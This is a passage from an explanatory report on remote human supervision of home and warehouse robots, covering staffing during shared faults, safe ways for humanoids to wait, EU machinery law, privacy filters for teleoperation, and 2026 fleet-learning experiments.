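Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes can also need help all at once. A power cut can darken a warehouse and stop its lifts, doors and chargers while the robots keep running on their batteries. The first requests might come from robots that can't see well or can't get through a door, and more could follow hours later from robots that couldn't recharge. Waymo had a similar problem when its own facilities lost power during the blackout.

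A network failure is harder to notice because robots that need help can't request it. The supervisor's screen may show an empty queue while dozens of robots are stuck, so the software should raise an alarm when many robots lose contact at the same time. When the connection returns, all their requests may arrive at once. Moving the work to another support centre doesn't help if the fault is in the warehouse's network.

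A faulty update can affect every robot that receives it. If a company has one robot in each of 10,000 homes, a local power cut would affect few of them, but a bad update could disable them all overnight. Waymo's cars also share software, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 of them for a software update after cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Companies can limit this risk by updating a small part of the fleet first. If one robot in 20 gets the new version and the company waits a few days before updating the rest, a fault that appears in that time affects 500 robots instead of all 10,000.

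When many requests have the same cause, a supervisor could answer them all at once. For example, the supervisor could confirm once that the lights are out, and software could pass that answer to all forty robots that asked. Waymo now does much the same when it marks a region as blacked out. Answering requests together could clear a queue far faster than adding staff. But a mistake would do more damage, because a wrong answer could put every robot in the fleet in danger at once, whereas the agent in Austin sent only one car past a school bus. A company should therefore have a second person check such an answer, or try it on a few robots first.

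## Remote supervisors for home robots, 2025 and 2026

A company with robots in thousands of homes could face the same shared faults without a pool of supervisors to handle them. 1X, which opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, sells remote help by appointment. Tau Robotics assigns a person to each robot for as long as it cleans. Weave Robotics comes closest to a warehouse's shared staff because its specialists correct a laundry-folding robot for only a few seconds at a time.

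### Booked sessions with NEO

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It works "autonomously by default" outside booked sessions, according to 1X's *NEO*. TBPN Digest (2025), citing the company's FAQ, reports that the experts who run these sessions are 1X employees in the United States. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that nobody teleoperates a NEO unless its owner requests it.

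It is much less clear which chores need an expert. At the launch, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. The same announcement listed folding laundry among NEO's chores, but the product page uses laundry as its example of a job for an expert. OODA Loop points out that the company has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous when NEO reaches customers.

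*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that 1X's humanoid robot, NEO, did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

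Customers can't yet provide better evidence. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that they booked 10,000 robots in five days, but in April the first robots off the production line were going to the company's staff for testing at home. On November 3, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming", with home deliveries promised by the end of the year.

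If the owner of each of those 10,000 robots booked a one-hour session every week, and each expert spent 30 hours a week at the controls, 1X would need about 330 experts. If an expert's time costs the company $30 an hour, weekly sessions would cost about $130 a month per robot, out of a $499 monthly subscription, while daily sessions would cost about $900. The company will probably have to limit sessions, charge extra for them, or accept losses until NEO can do more by itself.

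When experts work by appointment, a robot may also get stuck on a chore it was supposed to do alone, with no expert booked to help. Owners can control NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality device, so the first person to help might be the owner, who has no training and may be busy.

### A person for every Tau robot

Tau began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the trash and clear light clutter for $30 an hour. The invitation-only pilot is open to 1,000 households.

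Accounts of the operators' role differ. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that human technicians supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. But *Tau Robotics*, a page by Pebblebed, one of the company's investors, says a trained person elsewhere operates the robot in real time throughout each cleaning. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, similarly told a local television station that a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*.

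Koch told CBS News that the robot can't walk upstairs or decide where to vacuum on its own, and that people mostly direct it, which fits the second description better. Either way, a technician who has to watch one robot throughout a visit can't watch another, even if the AI controls many of the movements.

Koch plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If a visit lasts two hours and a technician can spend 30 hours a week at the controls, the service will need about 67 technicians. The price of a visit leaves little for their wages, since a robot that cleaned for 30 paid hours a week would bring in about $47,000 a year, less than the $50,000 it costs to make. The service therefore makes more sense as a way to collect training data than as a cheap way to clean.

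Another San Francisco company, Gatsby, also sends humanoids that customers book through an app. Its robot worked alone in a paying customer's apartment for about three hours, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. "Alone" means that nobody was with the robot, but it doesn't rule out a remote operator.

### Ten-second corrections for a laundry robot

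Weave's Isaac 0 stands on a fixed base beside a table and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. It can fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. When it encounters a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

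One person could help many such robots. If each robot needs a 10-second correction every 10 minutes, Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives a fan-out of 60. If the specialist also needs 20 seconds to see what has happened to the garment, each session lasts 30 seconds and fan-out falls to 20. When corrections are this short, specialists may spend most of each session getting oriented, and Weave's figure of 5 to 10 seconds may not include that time.

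Sunday, which makes a home robot called Memo, avoids teleoperation in homes. It collects training data before launch from people wearing special gloves, according to Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*. Weave instead pays for remote help now and learns from real homes sooner. Sunday has no queue for remote help, but Memo can still get stuck, and it must then recover by itself or wait for someone in the house.

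### An evening peak in a thousand homes

The three kinds of service need very different numbers of people in the early evening, when many owners are likely to want chores done. Suppose a company has robots in 1,000 homes in one city. On a typical evening, 300 owners want a one-hour chore done between 6 and 9 pm, and half of them want it between 7 and 8. Assume also that:

- With constant teleoperation, every chore occupies one operator for the full hour.
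- With booked sessions, the robot can do two-thirds of the chores alone, and an operator does the rest.
- With on-demand help, each working robot needs help every 10 minutes, for 30 seconds including orientation.

| Service | Operators needed, owners choose the hour | Operators needed, chores spread evenly over the evening | If all 150 robots working at 7:30 get stuck at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant teleoperation | 150 | 100 | Each robot already has an operator |
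| Booked sessions | 50 | 34 | 50 have an operator and 100 have nobody |
| On-demand help | 10 | 7 | Mean wait of 3.5 minutes, longest wait 7 minutes |

The last column assumes that owners choose the hour. By the Erlang C formula, the ten on-demand operators would answer in about four seconds on average on an ordinary evening. On-demand staffing looks by far the best use of staff, but it depends on the robots needing little help. If a bad software update made each robot need help every five minutes instead of every ten, the average wait would rise to about two minutes.

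A company that teleoperates its robots constantly avoids such a surge because it can't start more visits than it has operators. Its customers wait for an appointment, perhaps for days, while the robot stays switched off. But if the operators' building loses its network, all 150 robots lose their operators in the middle of a chore.

Booked sessions make the ordinary workload predictable, but the company has to decide in advance what to do about the other 100 robots. It could interrupt the 50 sessions, leaving some customers with unfinished chores, or keep a few operators free for emergencies. At 30 seconds per robot, five spare operators would need ten minutes to help 100 stuck robots. They would also need customers' permission to enter homes remotely without a booked session.

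A company could also spread the peak across time zones. If half of the 1,000 homes were on the American east coast and half on the west, the two peaks would come three hours apart and the same operators could cover both, which would halve the staff needed at the busiest hour. Tau can't do this while it serves only San Francisco, whereas 1X plans to deliver across the United States.

### Holding, standing, sitting and cutting power

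A laundry robot on a fixed base can stop until help arrives, since the worst likely result is a crumpled shirt. A humanoid can wait in several ways, but each can go wrong.

| Way to wait | What the robot needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep holding the object | Power and a secure grip | The grip slips, or somebody touches a hot or sharp object |
| Stand with empty hands | Power and working balance | Somebody bumps into the robot, or its battery runs out |
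| Sit or lie down | Clear floor and enough control to get down | The robot lands on something or blocks the way |
| Cut power to the motors | A body that is already supported | A standing robot collapses |

A two-legged robot keeps its balance through constant small corrections, so it needs working motors and sensors even when standing still. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge, so an owner who leaves it working at eight in the morning and comes home at six could not rely on it to stand beside a jammed door all day. It would have to sit down or reach its charger before the battery ran out.

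Cutting power, the usual way to stop a machine in an emergency, is dangerous for a standing humanoid because it could fall. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and is 1.68 metres tall. Its motors and joints move easily when pushed, which makes contact gentler, but unless its arms have brakes or another way to lock, they could sink when the power goes off and drop whatever they hold.

Tau's technicians can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor, according to CBS News. Lying down is better than falling, but the robot can fail to complete the movement. A robot lying in a narrow hallway may block the way out. Getting up can also be dangerous. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may thrash around and hit someone nearby as it tries to get up.

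Maginative's *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots* describes the plan for home trials of an earlier model, NEO Gamma, in which the robot controlled its own movement and balance while teleoperators handled navigation and tasks. With this division, a lost connection should not make the robot fall, but it can leave the robot without instructions in the middle of a task, for example while it is holding a knife.

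None of the four ways to wait is enough near a stove. If a robot gets stuck while heating oil, the burner stays on whether the robot stands, sits or loses power. The robot must first turn the burner off, so it must still be able to find and turn the right knob. A company that can't guarantee this could rule out hot stoves, much as Tau already excludes ladders, biohazards and anything involving medication. It could also connect the robot to a stove that software can switch off.

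A child can make a safe waiting state unsafe. A robot standing with a cup of hot tea may be safe until a toddler pulls at its arm, and a robot that sits down could trap a child behind it. Goldberg would keep such robots away from children. He also warns that a robot's grippers can pinch someone who tries to pick the robot up. 1X says NEO's soft covering leaves no exposed joints to pinch anyone, and lists a score below 250 on a crash-test measure of head injury. The score is hard to interpret without knowing which collision it describes, since an arm brushing an adult's head is very different from the whole robot falling on a small child.

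The presence of an adult may therefore matter as much as the remote supervisor. Tau's policy requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS. That person can move a child away, turn off a burner or pick up a robot that has fallen. 1X advertises that owners can leave NEO a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home. The home may then be empty, with nobody for the robot to hurt but also nobody to do a hard reset. The difficult case is a home where the only person is a child or an adult who can't move the robot.

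### What the European machinery law asks of a supervisor

The European Union's new machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply from January 2027, the year 1X plans to expand beyond the United States. It has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and alerts the supervisor to present or approaching danger. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not operate if the function is not active.

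These rules specify what a supervisor must be able to see and do, but they don't set a maximum number of robots per supervisor or a maximum response time, so one supervisor for 1,000 robots would not automatically break them. The company would still have to assess the risks of its design. If a robot depends on a person to stay safe, a credible assessment would have to include the queueing delay. The requirement to see the working area may also be hard to meet with blurred cameras in a home.

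An expert who guides NEO's hands through a load of laundry does much more than the supervisory function allows. The law's rules for remote-controlled machines seem to fit this kind of session better. They require a mobile machine to stop automatically if its driver loses control or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. The law also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, so a standing humanoid can't just cut its power and would probably have to get down safely first.

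The law may not cover home humanoids. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment laws cover them. A manufacturer could argue that a robot with Wi-Fi is such an appliance when a family buys it for its own chores. The argument would be weaker for a robot that a cleaning company operates in customers' homes.

Technical standards don't fill the gap yet. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. It covers mobile servant robots and treats instability as a hazard, but it does not say how many robots one remote supervisor may handle. In 2025, a committee was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It may help engineers decide how a humanoid should stop, but homes, unlike factories, can't keep children out of the robot's area.

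### Few incidents and fewer numbers

There is no well-documented case of a home robot injuring someone because remote help came late or was wrong. Merritt reports that NEO sometimes falls over, but not that it has hurt anyone. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety because the services are new and small. Even 1,000 visits without an injury would be consistent with a true rate of about one injury in 330 visits, which would mean about three injuries a week at the 1,000 weekly cleanings Tau hopes to reach.

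The companies also publish little that would help an outsider estimate the risk. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that a Scripps News report on Tau gave no fleet size or measure of autonomy. After the San Francisco blackout, California regulators could demand a count of robotaxi stops, and bystanders could film the stalled cars. But when a robot falls in a private kitchen, the owner and the company may be the only witnesses. Useful figures would include help requests per hour of work, the longest waits, the number of falls, and how often a robot failed to reach its safe waiting state.

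### Whether the helpers are temporary

The companies present human help as a temporary step toward full autonomy. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that it said lets NEO generate and carry out actions across countless situations. Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. According to Sacra, Weave has halved its human interventions by training on its own laundry data, although folding at a fixed table is a much narrower problem than cleaning a home.

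Others expect the transition to autonomy to be long. Goldberg told CBS News that effective home services such as cleaning need about another decade of research. Crowe (2025) writes in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that he has never seen a humanoid do a whole household chore. Doing the laundry, for example, would include emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away, but most demonstrations show only a short part. He thinks 1X should openly sell teleoperation as a service, with remote workers using a fleet of robots to clean homes, hotels and care facilities.

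The advantage of Crowe's proposal is that customers would know what they were buying and the company would budget for it. A company that expects to stop needing human helpers soon has less reason to hire enough of them, or to design robots that can safely wait several minutes for help. If autonomy then arrives late, the company could have thousands of robots in homes and too few people to help them.

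Progress in autonomy will also reduce staffing at different speeds in the three services. In the evening example, halving the requests would let the on-demand service use six operators instead of ten without longer waits. Booked sessions will be needed until the robot can do the whole chore, because an expert needed only for the last fold must still be available when the robot reaches it. Under constant teleoperation, the company would still need one person per robot even if the AI made half of the movements. Tau will save on staff only when a technician can safely look away from one robot to help another, and it will then have to choose which robot to help first.

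## Privacy limits on help in the home

A supervisor who is free to help a home robot may lack permission to look through its cameras. Owners have good reason to restrict what strangers see in their homes, but the restrictions can delay help or hide something the supervisor needs to see. This problem arose before NEO, in the Heaphy project at Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, where online gig workers controlled robots remotely. The project closed partly because of privacy concerns, as Butler, Huang and colleagues report in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015).

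### What a supervisor can see, hear and touch

NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones, according to iFixit. A supervisor can also move the robot, so they could open a drawer or turn over a letter to see what a fixed security camera could not show. OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats this access as a potential violation of privacy rights but reports no actual harm.

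Vargas reports in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force. But Road to VR suspects that 1X's experts, who guide the hands with two motion controllers, work by sight alone. If so, a filter that makes the picture less clear would weaken their only way of judging what the hands are doing.

1X wants data from homes to train NEO. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal. He describes privacy as a scale on which owners choose how much data to trade for a more useful robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that, in its FAQ, 1X promises not to sell the data or use it to build profiles of customers, and lets them opt out of helping to improve NEO.

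Opting out late has limited effect. Kathleen McGee, a technology and privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that it is virtually impossible to completely undo a model's training on someone's data. Opting out could also increase how much help robots need if people with crowded or unusual homes opt out most often, because NEO would then learn least about the homes where it is most likely to get stuck.

### The controls reported for NEO

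News reports describe four controls. Owners use an app to set the hours when experts may take over. TechRadar reports that experts also need the owner's permission, and The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can block remote control. The Israeli news site Ynet adds that 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear, and to let owners mark rooms that NEO can't enter under remote control. Road to VR describes blurring only as something NEO could potentially do.

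1X's launch documents confirm only part of this. In its launch announcement, the company says that owners schedule an expert, but doesn't mention approval of each connection, blocked rooms or blurring. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers website data such as contact details, payments and cookies, but doesn't mention video or sound from a robot. Customers accept this policy under the *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which don't mention remote operation.

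The controls may still exist, and the separate terms of sale that customers see when they buy may describe them. Customers can cancel and get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, so they have time to ask how each control works.

### Waiting for the owner

Waiting for an owner's approval can delay help far more than a shortage of supervisors. In the evening example with 1,000 homes, ten on-demand supervisors would answer in about four seconds on average. Suppose each session also needs the owner's approval, which takes one minute in four cases out of five and an hour in the fifth, when the owner is asleep or in a meeting. Approval would add nearly 13 minutes on average, and hiring more supervisors would not shorten that delay.

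The company can ask the owner's permission for remote help before it assigns a supervisor, so that the supervisor doesn't sit idle waiting for an answer. When many robots need help at once, software could ask all their owners at the same time, so that they answer while their robots are in the queue. But owners who are prompted often may learn to tap "yes" without reading, much as supervisors can learn to dismiss requests after false alarms.

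If set hours count as approval in advance, experts can help during those hours without waiting for the owner's permission. But if an owner allows experts between 6 and 9 pm and NEO gets stuck at 9:05, the next permitted help is almost 21 hours away, long after its battery runs out. Unless NEO can reach its charger or get down safely, a small fault will probably lead to a hard reset.

### Rooms and people the supervisor can't see

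A robot can get stuck in a room that is blocked to remote experts. If the block applies only to remote control, as Ynet's account suggests, NEO could enter a blocked bedroom by itself to collect laundry and trip over a cable where no expert is allowed to look. Blocking the room for the robot as well would prevent most such cases, but the owner would have to do the chores there.

Keeping the robot out of a room doesn't stop its cameras from seeing in. A wide-angle camera can film a bedroom from the hallway through an open door. Software could black out the doorway, but then the supervisor couldn't see a child about to run through it.

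Blurring may hide details of the person the robot is most likely to hit. Ynet mentions only faces, whereas The Jerusalem Post reports that NEO can blur whole figures. If only the face is blurred, the supervisor can see where somebody is standing and what their hands are doing, but perhaps not where they are looking. Blurring the whole figure could hide a toddler's fingers next to the gripper. Børnich says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, which rules out some injuries, but not those caused by the robot falling.

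The robot could use the clear image to keep its distance from people, while the supervisor sees a filtered picture with a plain outline of each person and the distance marked. If the software fails to detect somebody, it won't blur them, so the supervisor sees them clearly and that person loses their privacy. A filter over the whole picture protects privacy without having to detect anyone, but it can make a person harder to notice.

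### Experiments with filtered video

Butler and colleagues tested filters of this second kind. They argued that people operate robots remotely partly because software can't recognise every object. Software that can't identify an object may also fail to flag it as private, so they filtered the whole picture.

A first survey asked 50 people about a remotely operated robot in the home. Before the survey mentioned privacy, 22 people named it as a concern and 18 named harm to people or property. A second survey asked 47 people to rate four filters on pictures or videos of nine objects, including a credit card, pills and an unmade bed. People generally preferred filters that group neighbouring pixels of similar colour and give each group its average colour, which removes text but keeps the outlines of objects. One version also changed the colours to make familiar brands harder to identify.

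In the main experiment, 18 people operated a two-armed robot hidden behind a barrier. They had four minutes to put three objects into a box, and they did the task once with each of three views:

- The clean view showed the full camera image and a three-dimensional picture of the scene.
- The obscured view used the colour-changing filter, removed everything from the three-dimensional picture except the objects on the table, and blacked out anything too close to the camera.
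- The box view replaced each object with a plain box of about the right size.

Afterwards the participants took a quiz on what they had seen, such as whether there was medication on the table. Butler and colleagues then asked them to use the robot to find out as much as they could and gave them the quiz again.

People placed about as many objects with the obscured view as with the clean one. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use on a five-point scale, but 2.06 points better for privacy when someone was trying to snoop. When people snooped with the clean view, they pushed objects around to read the labels and held things up to the camera, and their quiz scores doubled. With the other two views, snooping did not significantly raise their scores. The box view was hard to use at first, but people improved greatly with practice.

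The result is encouraging for tidying a table. But 18 people may have been too few to reveal a modest loss of performance, and Butler and colleagues didn't measure accidental damage or put anyone near the robot. Without changes, the obscured view would be dangerous in a home because it blacks out whatever is closest to the camera, which could be a child.

*Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) reported two studies of altered robot video. In the first, people watched a recording of a robot exploring an office, and altering the video reduced privacy violations. In the second, the alterations protected privacy without making remote users worse at their task.

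*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) reports a survey of 149 people, who wanted lower camera resolution the closer the robot came to them. This preference makes safe supervision harder, because a supervisor needs the most detail when the robot is close enough to touch someone.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes software that conceals chosen objects in a robot's video as it moves. In an indoor test, the software guaranteed at least an 81 percent chance that privacy would hold for the whole run. If each of four weekly sessions had the same guarantee and the sessions were independent, the guarantee for the month would be only 43 percent. The software may do better than its guarantee, and its average success rate on longer videos was 97 percent. Still, an owner who hears that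 NEO hides private objects will probably expect better protection than this.

### When somebody else gets the camera

Filters and approvals protect a home only from people who connect to the robot through official channels. In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, as Australia's ABC News reported that October. In one Minnesota home, somebody accessed the robot's camera and remote control and shouted racist abuse through its speaker. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services. Security researchers had also found that an attacker could bypass the PIN for the video feed, because only the phone app checked it.

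An attacker could bypass a home robot's blocked rooms and set hours if only the app enforced them. The robot itself should refuse all connections outside the permitted hours. It should also filter the video before sending it, because blurring on the company's servers would not protect a live feed that an attacker had already intercepted.

A hacked humanoid could do more harm than a hacked vacuum cleaner because it has hands. A hacker controlling NEO might open the front door for a burglar. About a quarter of the people in Butler and colleagues' first survey mentioned break-ins or theft.

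Stored recordings create a further risk. McGee warns that data an owner considers private could be sought through a subpoena or search warrant, or obtained by an intruder. A company that deletes a session's video once the robot is working again has less data to lose or hand over, but it can't use the video for training.

### Visitors and children

The owner agrees to the robot's cameras, but guests, cleaners and children also appear in the pictures. In interviews for *Is it always watching?* (2025), about half the participants had privacy concerns about a home robot collecting sound and video. One wondered how much privacy a person would give up just by being near the robot.

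Domestic workers may find it hardest to object to a robot's cameras. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports that domestic workers in the UK had little or no control over their privacy in employers' homes with smart cameras. A nanny who asks an employer to switch off NEO's cameras may fear losing her job, so her silence is poor evidence of consent.

The GDPR, the European data protection law, exempts purely personal or household activities, but not companies that provide the means of recording. A company that lets its staff see video of visitors to a home and uses the video for training would need a legal basis for using the visitors' data and would normally have to inform them. Possible bases include consent and the company's legitimate interest, which the company must weigh against the interests of the people in the video, particularly children.

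The owner's exemption also has limits. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a home security camera fell outside a similar exemption in the earlier law because it also filmed a public space. A robot that opens the front door may also film the street.

American privacy rules vary by state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025, and noted that Sony couldn't sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data. That law could complicate 1X's reported promise to blur only people who don't want to appear. The software might have to recognise faces to identify those people, which blurring everyone would avoid.

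Companies can at least tell people about the cameras. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* opens from a QR code on the robot, names the companies responsible and lists video, sound and heat among the data the robot may collect. This is reasonable at a trade fair, but in a home, a guest close enough to scan the code is already on camera, and young children can't read the notice. Owners could warn guests beforehand, or end the session when guests arrive if the robot can safely stop mid-chore.

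### Showing less unless it is urgent

Supervisors can often help a robot without seeing a clear picture. To tell it which of three objects to pick up, a supervisor may need only a sketch with three boxes, like the box view in Butler and colleagues' experiment. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) suggests that better planning by home robots could leave remote experts to approve exceptions instead of doing the chores. Such approvals would expose much less of the home than an hour of teleoperation, but robots aren't yet reliable enough to need only approvals. In Figure AI's own evaluation, cited in the same paper, its robot completed 56 percent of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes.

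When a supervisor must guide the robot's hands, a depth image may be a good compromise. It shows the distance to each surface, so the writing on a letter disappears but the edge of the table remains. In *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (2026), operators did better with a three-dimensional image made of points than with camera video alone, and best with both. The study did not test privacy, and coloured points can still reveal a lot. Depth cameras also have trouble with transparent objects, so a supervisor might not see the glass in the robot's hand.

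The robot's software could choose the least revealing view that suits the request and send a clearer one only if the supervisor asks. Many people seem willing to accept this. In Butler and colleagues' second survey, 59 percent would show operators clearer images under some conditions, such as certain objects staying hidden or the operator asking first. Another 19 percent agreed without conditions, and 16 percent refused.

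In an emergency, there isn't time to wait for the owner to answer. The owner could agree in advance that a supervisor may get a clear view, even in a blocked room, if the robot has fallen near someone or left a burner on. The robot would record who looked, when, for how long and why, and send the record to the owner. The record wouldn't prevent abuse, but it would make abuse easier to discover if somebody read it.

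The trigger for emergency access has to be narrower than the one for an ordinary help request. With the stove monitor described earlier, a busy robot would raise a false alarm about every 44 minutes. If each alarm opened the cameras, strangers would look into the home several times a day when nothing was wrong. A robot with no connection can't use emergency access, so it still needs a safe waiting state.

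### The same few supervisors

An owner might accept help more easily from someone familiar. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues ran four online studies with animated videos of a home telepresence robot, and found that people's privacy judgements depended strongly on whether the operator was a stranger or a close confidante (*Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, 2019). A company employee who visits remotely every week is neither, so assigning regular supervisors would probably help less than that difference suggests.

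Restricting which homes each supervisor may look into makes the queue longer. The next table shows the effect of splitting the ten on-demand supervisors from the evening example into teams, each with access to only its own share of the homes. The robots need as much help as before, in sessions of 30 seconds.

| Who may look into a home | Robots working per team | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten | 150 | 4 s |
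| A team of five | 75 | 11 s |
| A team of two | 30 | 39 s |
| One person | 15 | 90 s |

These waits come from the Erlang C formula and assume that everyone turns up for work. If one member of a two-person team is ill, the other can't keep up and the queue keeps growing. Small teams also do worse when a fault affects only their homes. If all 30 robots assigned to one pair of supervisors got stuck at once, the last would wait seven minutes, compared with one minute if all ten supervisors could help.

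Supervisors who know the home could save some of this time. If a supervisor spends 20 of the 30 seconds getting oriented and familiarity halves that, the mean wait for a team of two falls from 39 seconds to about 7. But each pair would cover 200 of the 1,000 homes, and few people could remember where the furniture is in all of them. The company could send routine requests to the regular pair and urgent ones to any free supervisor, who would see a depth image first and a clear view only if that isn't enough.

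## Learning with fewer human corrections, 2026

When a home robot rarely needs help, strangers seldom have to see inside its owner's home. In Robohub, Hoque describes the hope that fleets will gradually need their supervisors less as they learn from them. Two large experiments in 2026 tested how much a fleet of real robots can improve when much or all of the new training data comes from its own attempts.

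### Sixteen robots that learn by trial and error

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language-action model on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT. Four of the eight tasks were shop work, such as restocking a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each usually took three to five minutes.

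Under Fleet-DAgger, the shared policy learns only by imitating supervisors, but these robots also learned from their own successes and failures. A successful attempt receives a reward of 1 and a failed one receives 0. A second network, called a critic, learns from past attempts how much each movement contributes to success. Training shifts the policy towards movements with high critic scores.

To rate a movement, the critic has to estimate how promising the resulting situation is. Suppose the recorded movements from that situation have values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.42, but a robot that can choose among them should do better than that. Wang and colleagues therefore use a higher point in the distribution, such as the lowest value with at least 70 percent of the movements at or below it, which is 0.8 here. When the values are widely spread, the software picks a lower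 point to avoid overestimating. On the long tasks, this method scored 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for one that estimates a single number directly.

The robots learned together for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The table compares the result with other ways of training the same kind of model.

| Training | Shop tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
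| Demonstrations, then human corrections on the fleet | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| Trial-and-error learning from old recordings | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| The same, then four hours of learning on the fleet | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95 percent average includes partial credit on the long tasks, so it is not quite a success rate. Human judges scored each step of those tasks separately and gave half a point for a step that needed a retry or had a minor flaw. A robot that completes seven of eight steps and then drops the teacup scores 88 percent for that attempt, even though a person still has to intervene.

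People also did a lot of work before the fleet started learning. The old recordings include 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. Together, these come to almost nine hours of human-guided recordings for every robot-hour of learning on the fleet.

During the four hours, operators took over when they judged that a robot needed correcting. Neither Wang and colleagues nor AGIBOT's own account, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), reports how many operators stood by or how often they stepped in. The experiment is good evidence that a fleet can improve within hours, but it doesn't show how many robots each supervisor could have covered.

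Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. Its rewards are only 1 or 0, so a robot that spills boiling water gets the same score as one that stops and does nothing.

### Finding the success that a failure needed

The 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, did without new human corrections once the robots had a reasonable policy. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, uses each failure to decide which past successes the robots should study. For example, if a robot fails to get the second flower into a vase, the following happens:

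1. An operator marks the attempt as a failure. The software takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recording stops, because the last frames may show only the aftermath.
2. The software describes each moment by what the cameras saw and how the robot's joints were positioned.
3. It searches the stored successes of the whole fleet for stretches that look most like those three seconds. A matching stretch can last up to twice as long, since robots work at different speeds.
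4. It keeps the ten best matches, which should show other robots getting the second flower in, and adds a second of movement before and after each.
5. Training then uses those movements more often. The extra weight fades as new failures bring up other matches.

The robots never imitate the failed movements. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the policy they started from succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Training with the search raised this to 86.7 percent, while imitating all their successes equally, without the search, lowered it to 64.2 percent.

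The researchers tested each finished policy 120 times on two robots that were not used in training. They also had six teleoperators do each task 20 times.

| Task | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in fleet learning | Human teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
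| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |

Fleet learning cut the average failure rate from 19 percent to under 3 percent, a gain of 16 percentage points in average success. But the earlier stage with human corrections had raised average success by 45 points.

A small fleet may not get this benefit. On phone packing, success after fleet learning was 50.8 percent with four robots and 70.8 percent with eight, both below the starting policy's rate. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the small fleets had fewer successes to search. Four robots might catch up if they ran longer, but the study did not test this.

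### When people still corrected the robots

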